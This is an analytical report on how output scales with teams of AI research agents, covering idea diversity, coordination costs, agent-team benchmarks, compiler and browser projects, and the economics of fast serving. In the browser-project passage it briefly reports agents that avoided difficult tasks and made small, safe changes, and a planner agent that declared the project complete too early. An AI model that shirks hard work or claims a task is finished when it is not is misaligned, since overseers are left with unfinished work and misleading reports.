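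Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to different requests make a poor comparison, since any two answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. They used pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the ideas were told apart, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains even by this comparison. Nobody knows whether people's answers would be less repetitive. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them.

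Sorting answers by content avoids the problem with similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues used a model to label what each of 750 metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 80% of them, and the rest were spread over many rarer comparisons. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics. Across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for just under half of the answers that could be sorted. If research proposals were equally concentrated, nearly half of the instances would start on the same project unless someone assigned them different ones. However, writing metaphors is very different from proposing experiments, and neither study connects its similarity scores to the correlation ρ in the quality of research results.

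### Automated alignment researchers with and without different starting points

Anthropic's 2026 experiments come closer to the case that matters, because the agents did research and received a score for the result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's judgments as a guide. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

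Nine agents worked in parallel, shared their findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. In one setting, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools for examining a model's internals or changing the weight given to different training examples. This team reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000. A second team of nine started without directions. Its agents soon settled on similar ideas, such as having the strong model learn from its own outputs, and made slower progress. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), this team still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers, or just under 0.7.

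The comparison used one team per setting, so luck could explain part of the gap. Later in 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a similar test with more repetitions and got a different result (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). Teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of bad behavior. One problem was making a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. For this problem, the experiment compared teams given no human idea, teams given one idea that all five agents shared, and teams given a different idea for each agent, with seven runs of each kind.

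The teams with five different ideas did no better than the others, and the teams without any human idea finished slightly ahead. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and used Shannon entropy to calculate how many equally common families would give the same variety. Teams with five different ideas started with the equivalent of 3.7 families, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the run every kind of team was down to about 1.3.

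The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. In the earlier one, agents received vague directions and had to work out their own ideas, while in the later one they received a complete proposal, which they had to implement before they could abandon it. Wen and colleagues also found in preliminary tests that specific ideas Claude had generated in advance led to much worse results than vague directions. Many of those ideas were variations on the same method, and others sounded good but didn't work.

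Agents may also have good reason to agree. On sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used one type of training. But the agents could read one another's results, and on two other problems they switched to a different type of training once it scored better. Methods of the same type can also differ in their data and details, so the 98% share doesn't mean that 98% of the work was duplicated. Across ten problems, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the variety of a team's ideas and its progress.

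More variety should help most when the popular method is not the best one. In two further runs, the agents could test a method only if another model rated it surprising enough given the published literature. On sycophancy, the best method closed 34% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23% without the filter. On power seeking, the best method closed 41% of the gap with or without the filter. In a separate audit with simulated conversations, the method found with the filter did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

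Assigning agents different directions looks like an easy precaution against duplicated work, but its benefit is uncertain. It removes repetition at the start but won't keep agents spread across methods once they can see which one scores highest. Neither experiment varied the number of agents, so neither shows how much a tenth or hundredth agent would have added.

### Shared findings, mixed models and varied prompts

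Shared findings let an instance skip work that another has finished and build on the result. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a team working on sycophancy, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%, though they ran each version only once. How findings are shared also matters. Wen and colleagues got the best results by copying all findings into each agent's own workspace, where the agent could come across results it would not have thought to search for. Reading everyone's findings takes more effort as the team grows.

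Sharing can also make agents more alike. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines more than 10,000 AI-written research proposals on 20 topics and attributes the loss of variety mainly to how the agents are connected and influence one another, and less to the limits of the underlying model. If that is right, an organization could preserve some variety by having its instances write their proposals separately and share results only after the experiments. The shared results would still help the instances avoid repeating one another's failures.

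Using several different models can reduce the correlation between attempts. At a correlation of 0.7, the best of 1,000 attempts is 1.8 standard deviations above average. Lowering the correlation to 0.5 gives the same gain with only 100 attempts. The advantage disappears, however, if the more varied attempts are on average 0.4 standard deviations worse, which could happen if the organization has to include weaker models.

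The evidence that different models give different answers is indirect. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked the 50 most alike, which came from about 8 models. All 50 would have come from one model if every model had its own style of answer. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would have come from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Mixing models therefore probably adds some variety, but neither study tested teams of researchers.

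Changing the prompt is easier. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models with five rewordings of the metaphor request, such as asking for an unexpected comparison or telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. All five made the texts more varied. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be sorted fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving instances different personalities may therefore change how they write more than what they propose. Changing the sampling settings is not a reliable fix either. Jiang and colleagues tried a method designed to increase variety, and 61% of the pairs of answers still scored above 0.8.

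According to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, combining remedies for repetition helps only if they address different causes. Using two kinds of creative prompt, for example, may cost twice as much as using one and produce no more variety. An organization can test this for a particular team by running a pilot and counting the distinct ideas with and without each remedy.

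Trammell agrees that today's instances think too much alike but expects this to change. Developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a human brain, so he thinks that fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and continual learning (each instance learning from its own work) should eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. He doesn't estimate the cost or the date. This diversity would also weaken another advantage he mentions, that instances with identical weights and contexts are easy to coordinate. Until someone demonstrates such a team, anyone making an estimate for copies of one model should assume that the copies' attempts are correlated and test several values of ρ.

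## Counting the cost of dividing, coordinating and merging the work

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The extra people create work because someone has to divide the tasks again, the people who know the project have to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

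Suppose five programmers have ten person-months of work left, so they need two more months. Five newcomers join. For a month the newcomers produce nothing, and training them takes half of the original programmers' time, so the team completes 2.5 person-months of work. Ten trained people then need about three weeks for the remaining 7.5, and the project finishes about a week early. If training takes all of the original programmers' time, the newcomers save no time, and any time spent dividing the tasks again makes the project late.

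Communication grows faster than team size. If everyone has to stay in contact with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five people, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. If each contact takes 1% of a person's time, the members of a team of 50 spend 49% of their time on contacts, and the team does the work of about 25 people. The members of a team of 100 spend 99% of their time on contacts, and the team does the work of one person.

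Few teams need every member to talk to every other member. If a hundred people work in ten groups of ten and only the group leaders talk across groups, the number of pairs who talk falls from 4,950 to 495. But news takes longer to reach other groups, and a busy leader can hold up the nine other people in the group.

### The Universal Scalability Law

In the 1990s Neil Gunther, who studies the performance of computer systems, combined the cost of waiting and the cost of communication in one formula, the Universal Scalability Law. He developed it for computers, but it can also describe a team of AI instances:

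output of N instances relative to one = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

The number a stands for contention, the share of the work for which instances have to take turns. For example, instances have to merge changes into a shared code base one at a time, because each merge starts from the result of the one before. The number b stands for the extra work of keeping two instances consistent, such as when one has to read the other's results and change its own plan.

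If b is 0, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with a as the sequential share, and output levels off without ever falling. If b is above 0, output falls once the team is large enough. With a = 0.05, the difference looks like this:

| Instances | Output with b = 0 | Output with b = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 times | 6.5 times |
| 31 | 12.4 times | 9.0 times |
| 100 | 16.8 times | 6.3 times |
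| 1,000 | 19.6 times | 0.95 times |

At b = 0.001, output peaks near 31 instances, at about 9 times the output of one, and falls to 6.3 times at 100. A thousand instances would produce slightly less than one alone. Growing the team all the way to the peak is rarely worthwhile, because 31 instances cost 55% more to run than 20 and produce only 5% more.

Output peaks at √((1 − a)/b) instances, so the location of the peak depends mostly on b. Halving a leaves the peak at 31 instances and raises peak output from 9.0 to 11.6 times that of one instance. Cutting b to a tenth instead moves the peak to about 97 instances and raises peak output to 14.4 times that of one instance. An organization that wants hundreds of instances on one project therefore has to arrange the work so that most of them never need to coordinate with each other.

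Two pilot teams of different sizes are enough for a rough estimate of a and b. If C is a team's output relative to one instance, the formula can be rearranged to

(N/C − 1) / (N − 1) = a + bN

Suppose 5 instances produce 4.1 times as much as one, and 20 instances produce 8.6 times as much. The left-hand side is then 0.055 for the small team and 0.070 for the large one. Dividing the increase by 15, the number of instances added, gives b = 0.001, which leaves a = 0.05. The estimated peak is very sensitive to small measurement errors. If the larger team's output had been 8.2 or 9.0 instead of 8.6, the estimated peak would be at 26 or 39 instances. The law also assumes that a and b stay the same as the team grows, but an organization would probably manage 100 instances differently from five.

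Token use also points to an efficient team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied teams of AI agents developing applications and found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. In larger teams, each agent used more tokens and the total kept rising. These figures measure token use, not output, so they don't show that eight agents produced the most.

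### A controlled comparison of agent teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on the same tasks, with the same prompts and tools:

- In an independent team, three agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, a lead agent assigned work to three others and checked what they returned, for up to five rounds.
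- In a decentralized team, three agents debated with one another for three rounds.
- A hybrid team had a lead agent and also let the other agents talk to each other.

The experiment tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models ranged from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change when a team replaces it, so +81% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

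| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on many websites) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Workbench (office tasks such as email and scheduling) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
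| PlanCraft (making objects in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Decentralized teams did best on BrowseComp-Plus, gaining 9%, and on Workbench, gaining 6%. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%.

The logs show why finance and Minecraft came out so differently. In one Minecraft task, a single agent took three steps to look up the recipe for a wall, move six blocks into place and craft it. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. A financial question has parts that don't depend on each other, so one agent could read the news while another went through company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these searches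 one after another and covered less.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams tended to do worse than a single agent wherever the single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistics don't support it that firmly. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be correlated. After a correction for this, success rates were still clearly higher where single agents do well. The evidence that extra agents are less useful when the single agent is strong was weaker, since a pattern that strong would arise by chance about one time in ten.

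### How errors spread

A lead agent that checks the others' work can stop a mistake before it reaches the final answer. Kim and colleagues put the spread of errors, relative to a single agent, at 17.2 times in independent teams, 7.8 times in decentralized teams, 5.1 times in hybrid teams and 4.4 times in centralized ones. These factors are estimates, based on the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many more answers were wrong. Independent teams failed 63% of the tasks and single agents failed 53%, a ratio of only about 1.2.

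Central checking mainly reduced mistakes in which an agent overlooks a fact the team has already established. The rate of these mistakes was 8% in centralized teams and 24% in independent ones. But more complicated coordination creates other mistakes. The rate of misread messages and conflicting assignments was 2% in centralized teams and 12% in hybrid teams, where agents communicated with both a lead and each other.

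Centralized teams that mixed weaker and stronger models did better when the stronger model filled the worker roles than when it was the lead. This held for all three companies' models on BrowseComp-Plus. These mixed teams still did worse than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, by 13 percentage points on average.

### Small teams and short tasks

Kim and colleagues aimed to give every arrangement the same budget, about 4,800 tokens per task, so that only the division of labor would differ. Their other figures suggest that the teams used more tokens than single agents. Centralized teams had almost the same average success rate as single agents but only a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which would require about three times as many tokens.

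The paper concludes that teams hit a hard limit beyond three or four agents. The number of turns, in which an agent reasons and responds, grew roughly with the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a team about triples its turns. Extrapolated to ten agents, the fitted formula gives 157 turns, compared with 7 for a single agent. A budget of 4,800 tokens would then leave about 30 tokens per turn, hardly enough for a sentence or two. This limit comes from the fixed budget, but an organization that adds instances usually pays for more tokens as well. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, teams based on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, which is also hard to reconcile with a limit of four.

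The tasks were also short. An expert needs 15 to 30 minutes to answer one of the financial questions, while a research project can take months, which gives a team far more time to make up for the effort of dividing the work. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each combination was tested on only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

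The results may also change with newer models. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back. When they applied it to three later models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best with each model, and it was wrong all three times. The best team beat the single agent by 7% with GPT-5.2, but 39% with Gemini 3 Pro and 41% with Gemini 3 Flash.

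The contrast between tasks with separate parts and tasks in which each step changes the next probably carries over to research. The percentages are weak evidence about teams of a hundred.

### Sixteen instances write a compiler

Large software projects give some idea of what happens with bigger teams and longer tasks. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. They worked for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their 100,000-line compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

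The instances chose their own tasks, with no lead agent to assign them. An instance claimed a task by placing a text file in a shared folder, and if two claimed the same one, the version control system made the second choose another. Each instance worked on its own copy of the code, merged the others' changes into it and then uploaded the result. The changes often conflicted, but the instances could resolve the conflicts themselves.

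Dividing the work was easy at first, because the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests and each instance could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each instance worked on compiling a different small program. Then the team moved on to the Linux kernel, which was a single large test. Every instance ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 instances made about as much progress there as one would have.

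Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files that the new compiler had compiled. If it didn't, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. This let the instances find different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files failed together although each worked separately, and finding these pairs required another method.

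The number of instances was the same before and after this change, so a value of λ measured during the kernel work would have been far too low for the rest of the project. But the solution depended on having a correct compiler to compare with. A team looking for a better training method has no finished method to test its partial work against.

Towards the end, new features frequently broke existing ones. Carlini added automatic tests that rejected such changes, but he still couldn't get the team past several of the compiler's limitations. The project also had an unusually clear goal. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM. Lattner found the result closer to a competent textbook implementation than to an experimental research compiler.

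### Hundreds of agents write a browser

In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, published Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, which describes a larger project. Lin reports that hundreds of agents spent close to a week building a web browser of more than a million lines of code.

In Cursor's first design, all agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. Some agents kept the lock too long or forgot to release it, and others failed while holding it. Twenty agents slowed down to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Lin later gave the figure as one to three in *Towards self-driving codebases*. If waiting for the lock was the only cause, an output of two to three means that the coefficient *a* in the Universal Scalability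 Law was between 0.3 and 0.5. At those values, even an unlimited number of agents could not have produced more than about three times as much as one.

Cursor then removed the lock. Agents could read the file at any time, but a change failed if another agent had altered the file in the meantime. This reduced the waiting. But no agent was responsible for any part of the browser, so the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

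Separating planners from workers helped much more. An early version had one agent that planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code, merged changes and decided when the work was finished. It handled this combination of jobs badly, sometimes ceasing to assign work or declaring the project complete too early. In the final design, a main planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to another planner, which can divide that part again. Each worker receives one task and works on its own copy of the code without communicating with other workers. It then sends a single report, including any problems it noticed, to the planner that assigned the task.

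This design greatly reduces the number of communicating pairs, which makes b in the law small. A hundred workers who all talk to one another form 4,950 pairs, while a hundred workers who each report to a planner need a hundred connections, plus a few between planners. However, the workers know little about the rest of the project, so two of them sometimes change the same code. Cursor accepted these conflicts and left them to be resolved later.

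At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits (saved changes) an hour, and Lin reports that token use grew in proportion to the number of agents. Cursor wanted to know whether ten times as much computing power could produce ten times as much meaningful output, but these figures measure only activity. Some of that activity was wasted, because the agents' first version of the browser had a structure that couldn't grow into a full browser. Lin blames the original instructions for that structure.

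### From code to research

Both accounts come from the people who built the projects, and their employers sell AI models or coding tools. Neither project had a comparison, such as the same project run with a quarter as many agents, so neither shows how much the additional agents contributed.

Code with good tests is also easier to divide than research. The failing tests serve as a list of tasks, and an agent learns within minutes whether it has finished one. A research team has to write its own list, and an unexpected result can make much of it pointless. Testing an idea may take days of computing, and two improvements that work separately may not work together, so merging research results often requires another experiment.

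In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a system that runs many research projects at once. They trace its main coordination problem to this parallelism, because something has to decide which project to continue, which result needs criticism and which line of work to stop. A language model makes these decisions by reading the current state of each project. The agents pass on their work through files, including shared notes on the literature, so they don't need to talk directly. Sun and colleagues report that the system ran for a month without human intervention. This shows that a model can keep many projects moving, but not that it chooses the right ones. AGON leaves people to judge which results matter.

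### What a team costs in tokens

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that answers questions by searching the web and other sources, a much narrower activity than AI research. A lead agent plans the search, hands parts of it to subagents and combines their findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher on an internal test than Claude Opus 4 working alone. It did well on questions with many separate parts, such as naming all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500.

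A single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, or about 3.75 times as many as a single agent. If these averages also applied to the internal test, the multi-agent system's 90% higher score would correspond to an exponent of about 0.5. This comparison is rough because a test score isn't the same as research output and some of the tokens came from a cheaper model.

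It isn't clear how much of the gain came from working in parallel. On BrowseComp, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and it concluded that teams work mainly because they spend enough tokens on the problem. A single agent might have achieved much of the same gain with a larger token budget, as long as everything fitted into its context (the text a model can consider at once). The small gains that Kim and colleagues found on BrowseComp-Plus, where they tried to keep budgets equal, are consistent with this. A laboratory that tests a team against a single agent should therefore give the single agent as many tokens as the whole team.

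Speed is a stronger argument for the team. Running three to five subagents at once, each using several tools at the same time, cut the time needed to answer complex questions by up to 90%.

Poor delegation wasted some of the effort in early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system. In one case, the lead agent told its subagents to research the semiconductor shortage but gave no further instructions. One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Early agents also launched 50 subagents for simple questions or distracted each other with too many updates. Anthropic now tells the lead agent to give each subagent a goal, an output format, suggested sources and clear boundaries. It also sets rough team sizes, from one agent for a simple fact to more than ten for complex research.

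Anthropic considers most coding less suitable for teams than research, by which it means gathering information. This need not contradict the experience with the compiler and the browser, because the comparison is with work in which each subagent can read different pages without affecting the others. Programmers who change one code base do affect each other, and so do researchers who try to improve one model.

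### What copies save

Adding AI instances avoids some of the extra work that Brooks described. A new instance already has all the skills of the others, so nobody has to train it. In the example of the late project, five newcomers who needed no training would cut the remaining time from two months to one. An organization can also copy an instance mid-task, with everything in its context, so that ten copies can follow ten leads without a briefing. If the team turns out to be too large, the organization can stop some of the instances.

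Instances also leave complete records of their work, whereas a manager of human researchers has to piece together what happened from meetings and memory. Cursor logged every message, action and command output with a timestamp, and could replay whole sessions. Its staff used an AI tool to search the logs for patterns and found, for example, that many agents were running the same version control command at once and getting in each other's way.

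What one instance learns can be passed to every other instance. Anthropic had an agent try out a badly described tool dozens of times and rewrite the description. Agents that later used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. In a human organization, every employee would have to read the new instructions and remember them.

These advantages shrink after the instances start, because each one sees different things and their contexts diverge. In the compiler project, every session started without memory of the earlier ones, and Carlini found that instances spent a lot of time working out the state of the project. He had them keep detailed notes for their successors, which helped but took effort to write and read. Copying an old instance's context would avoid this, but it would also copy the instance's mistakes. Cursor's agents needed regular fresh starts because they drifted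 from their goals or became fixed on one approach.

Instances that share findings through a log still have to read it. Suppose each instance writes 2,000 tokens an hour about its findings and reads everything the others write. Each instance then reads 18,000 tokens an hour in a team of ten and 198,000 in a team of a hundred, where the whole team reads almost 20 million. Anthropic's lead agent could hold only 200,000 tokens in its context, so an hour of updates from the larger team would nearly have filled it. Summaries shorten the reading but leave out details that someone may need later.

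Instances with identical weights can still misunderstand each other, as the subagents did when they misread a short instruction. Identical weights also don't help instances choose different tasks, so they may still duplicate each other's work. Using copies probably reduces the effort of training and briefing far more than the effort of merging, which depends on how closely the parts of the work are connected.

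### Signs that coordination has become the limit

Queues are the easiest sign of contention to measure. Cursor once routed all changes through an integrator, an agent that handled quality control and merging. It became a bottleneck with hundreds of workers, and Cursor removed it because the workers could resolve conflicts themselves. An integrator that needs one minute per change can handle 60 workers that each finish one change an hour, and a 61st only makes the queue longer. An organization should record how long each instance waits and what it waits for. If the share of time spent waiting rises with the number of instances, contention is growing.

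Waiting for the slowest worker is harder to notice, because most of the team appears to have finished. Suppose tasks take 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. A lead agent waits an average of 83 minutes for all of its workers to finish if it has ten, and 98 minutes if it has a hundred. Anthropic's research system had this problem when it was described in 2025, and so did one of Cursor's early designs. Cursor solved it by letting the lead agent assign new tasks while others were still running.

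Another warning sign is that one small error stops everyone. When Cursor required every change to be correct, a single typing mistake could halt the system. Many agents abandoned their own tasks to fix it and overwrote each other's repairs. Cursor got more done by tolerating a small, steady number of errors, and Lin suggests cleaning them up in a separate version before release. Research teams can tolerate fewer errors, because an undetected error in a shared result can mislead every experiment that builds on it.

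Large teams also have more failures. If each instance has a 1% chance of crashing in a given hour, a team of 20 gets through the hour without a crash 82% of the time, but a team of 300 only 5% of the time. A crash does little harm if the other instances can carry on, but it can stop the whole team if the crashed instance held a lock.

Instances can shift to a different type of work before the amount they produce changes. If they keep submitting more changes while the hard problems stay open, they may be avoiding tasks that would bring them into conflict with each other, as Cursor's instances did. Rising token use per accepted result is also a warning sign, especially if messages and repeated repairs account for most of the increase.

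Some of these signs also appear when hardware is the bottleneck. Hundreds of Cursor's agents shared one large computer, and its disk couldn't keep up when they all compiled the browser at once. Splitting the code into many self-contained parts greatly reduced the time agents spent waiting for compilation, and output rose several-fold.

If an organization temporarily halves the number of instances and total output hardly changes, something the instances share is limiting them. To identify it, the organization can restore the full number and give the instances unrelated projects on the same machines. If output per instance recovers, coordination was the limit. If it stays low, the cause is more likely to be the disk, the network or a shortage of chips.

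## Choosing between more instances, faster instances and longer runs

Suppose that output per month equals the speed of the instances times their number N raised to the power λ:

output = speed × N^λ

Speed has no exponent because an instance that works twice as fast also finishes sequential steps in half the time. Whether a laboratory should pay for faster instances or more instances therefore depends on λ and the price of speed.

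### The break-even value of λ

AI companies charge by the token. Suppose a faster version of a model runs s times as fast and costs p times as much per token. It also produces s times as many tokens in an hour, so an hour of its work costs s × p times as much as an hour of a standard instance's work. The break-even value follows in four steps:

1. One fast instance produces s times the output of one standard instance.
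2. The same money pays for s × p standard instances over the same period.
3. Together, those standard instances produce (s × p)^λ times the output of one.
4. Speed is therefore the better purchase if s is greater than (s × p)^λ, which means that λ is below ln(s) / ln(s × p).

In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6. It ran 2.5 times as fast and cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with the usual $5 and $25 (Willison, 2026). With a speedup of s = 2.5 and a per-token price ratio of p = 6, one fast instance cost as much as 15 standard ones, and the break-even value of λ was 0.34. At λ = 0.5, the 15 standard instances would have produced 3.9 times as much as one standard instance, compared with 2.5 times for the fast instance.

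Six standard instances use far fewer tokens than 15 and cost only 40% as much as the fast instance. Comparing the fast instance with six standard instances gives a break-even value of 0.51, but that comparison is not at equal cost.

Speed has since become cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* announced a threefold price cut for fast mode, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40 for standard use and $16 and $80 for a mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI's terms for its coding tool Codex are less favorable. According to OpenAI's *Speed*, Codex's fast mode is 1.5 times as fast and uses 2 or 2.5 times as many credits, depending on the model.

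| Offer | Speed (s) | Price per token (p) | Standard instances for the same money | Speed is better if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.5 | 6 | 15 | 0.34 |
| The same, with a launch discount | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 0.45 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 0.31 |

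The same inequality gives the highest price worth paying, which is s^(1/λ − 1) times the standard price per token. For a 2.5-fold speedup, that is 1.5 times the standard price at λ = 0.7, 2.5 times at 0.5 and 4 times at 0.4. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* describes a service that runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times the standard speed. A 14-fold speedup would be worth up to 3 times the standard price at λ = 0.7 and 52 times at λ = 0.4.

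### Waiting, team size and prices

Faster thinking doesn't shorten an experiment's run. In the 10-day experiment described earlier, an instance thinks and codes for 6 days and waits 4 days for the run. At 2.5 times the speed, the thinking and coding take 2.4 days and the whole experiment takes 6.4 days, an overall speedup of only 1.56 times. If the instance uses no tokens while it waits, Fable 5.2's break-even value falls from 0.57 to 0.39. An instance that can work on something else during the run loses less of the speedup.

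OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast* (August 2026) describes researchers who launch a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning. OpenAI expects its faster service to allow several rounds during a working day. That could happen if the models' thinking took up most of the night, but faster models won't shorten an experiment that itself runs on the chips for eight hours.

The advertised speed is also a maximum. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* page for developers, the model mainly writes faster, with less improvement in the delay before its first word. An agent that makes many short tool calls may therefore gain much less than one that writes long programs. If the real speedup is 2 and the price per token is still double, the break-even value is 0.5.

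A large team has more reason to buy speed than a small one, because λ usually falls as a team grows. Suppose 20% of a project is sequential and every instance uses tokens the whole time. At Fable 5.2's prices, five standard instances cost as much as one fast instance. The five work 2.8 times as fast as a single standard instance, and the fast one works 2.5 times as fast. With 20 times the budget, 100 standard instances would work 4.8 times as fast as a single standard instance, and 20 fast instances would work 10.4 times as fast.

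Prices are also a poor guide to what speed costs a developer that owns its chips. They include a profit margin and depend on demand, and the price multiple for Anthropic's fast mode fell from 6 to 2 within months while the advertised speedup stayed the same. Customers also can't always buy as much speed as they want. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for Claude Code, its coding tool, fast mode has a separate usage limit, and users who exceed it return to standard speed.

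The first time a user switches to fast mode in the middle of a run, they pay the full fast price for the entire conversation so far. For an instance of Fable 5.2 with 500,000 tokens in its context, that is $8, compared with 10 cents to reread the same text from storage at standard speed. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and tight deadlines, and standard mode for long autonomous tasks. But a laboratory racing to finish a chain of dependent steps may reasonably use fast mode for long tasks too.

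### Why faster serving wastes hardware

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory and use them in calculations. One reading can serve many requests at once, so providers process requests in batches. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the simplest case, a model on a single chip, where the time per token is the longer of

reading time = size of the weights in bytes / memory speed

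and

calculation time = 2 × number of weights × batch size / calculation speed

An H100, an Nvidia chip, can read 3.3 trillion bytes and perform 10^15 operations per second. To generate one token with a model that has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, it needs 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights but only 0.016 milliseconds for the calculations. A chip that serves one request at a time therefore calculates for only 0.3% of the time. In the same 4.8 milliseconds, it could generate a token for each of about 300 requests, at a 300th of the cost per token.

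In *Reiner Pope*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Pope, the head of the chip company MatX, why fast modes cost so much more. Pope named batch size as the main reason. He put the efficient batch at about 300 requests for most chips, but larger for models that use only some of their weights for each token. A DeepSeek model that activates 32 of its 256 expert networks needs about 2,400. The cost per token levels off beyond the efficient batch size, so a "slow mode" for patient customers could not be much cheaper than an efficient standard mode.

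A provider can raise speed by spreading the model over more chips, so that each chip reads a smaller part of the weights. The chips then have to combine their results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes longer with more chips. In a simple version of Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B (an open language model with 70 billion weights) reaches its top speed of 234 tokens per second on about 26 chips, and adding more would slow it down.

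Larger batches also mean more data in each exchange, so the fastest setups use small batches and leave most of their capacity unused. In Erdil's full model, an efficient setup for DeepSeek-V3 uses 54 chips, handles 247 requests at once and gives each user 116 tokens per second at $1.10 per million tokens. The fastest setup uses 14 chips to handle a single request at 215 tokens per second. If each chip costs $2 an hour, this costs about $36 per million tokens. That is 1.9 times the speed for 33 times the price, which is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.15.

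Smaller cuts in batch size raise the cost per token less. *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025) measured a Llama model on a small device built for use outside data centers. With batches of 128 requests, the device produced 558 tokens per second and took 22 seconds per batch. With batches of 32, it took 10 seconds but produced only 184 tokens per second. Replies therefore came 2.2 times as fast at three times the cost per token, which gives a break-even value of 0.42. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in data centers, where operators want both quick replies and high total output but can raise total output only by making each request wait longer.

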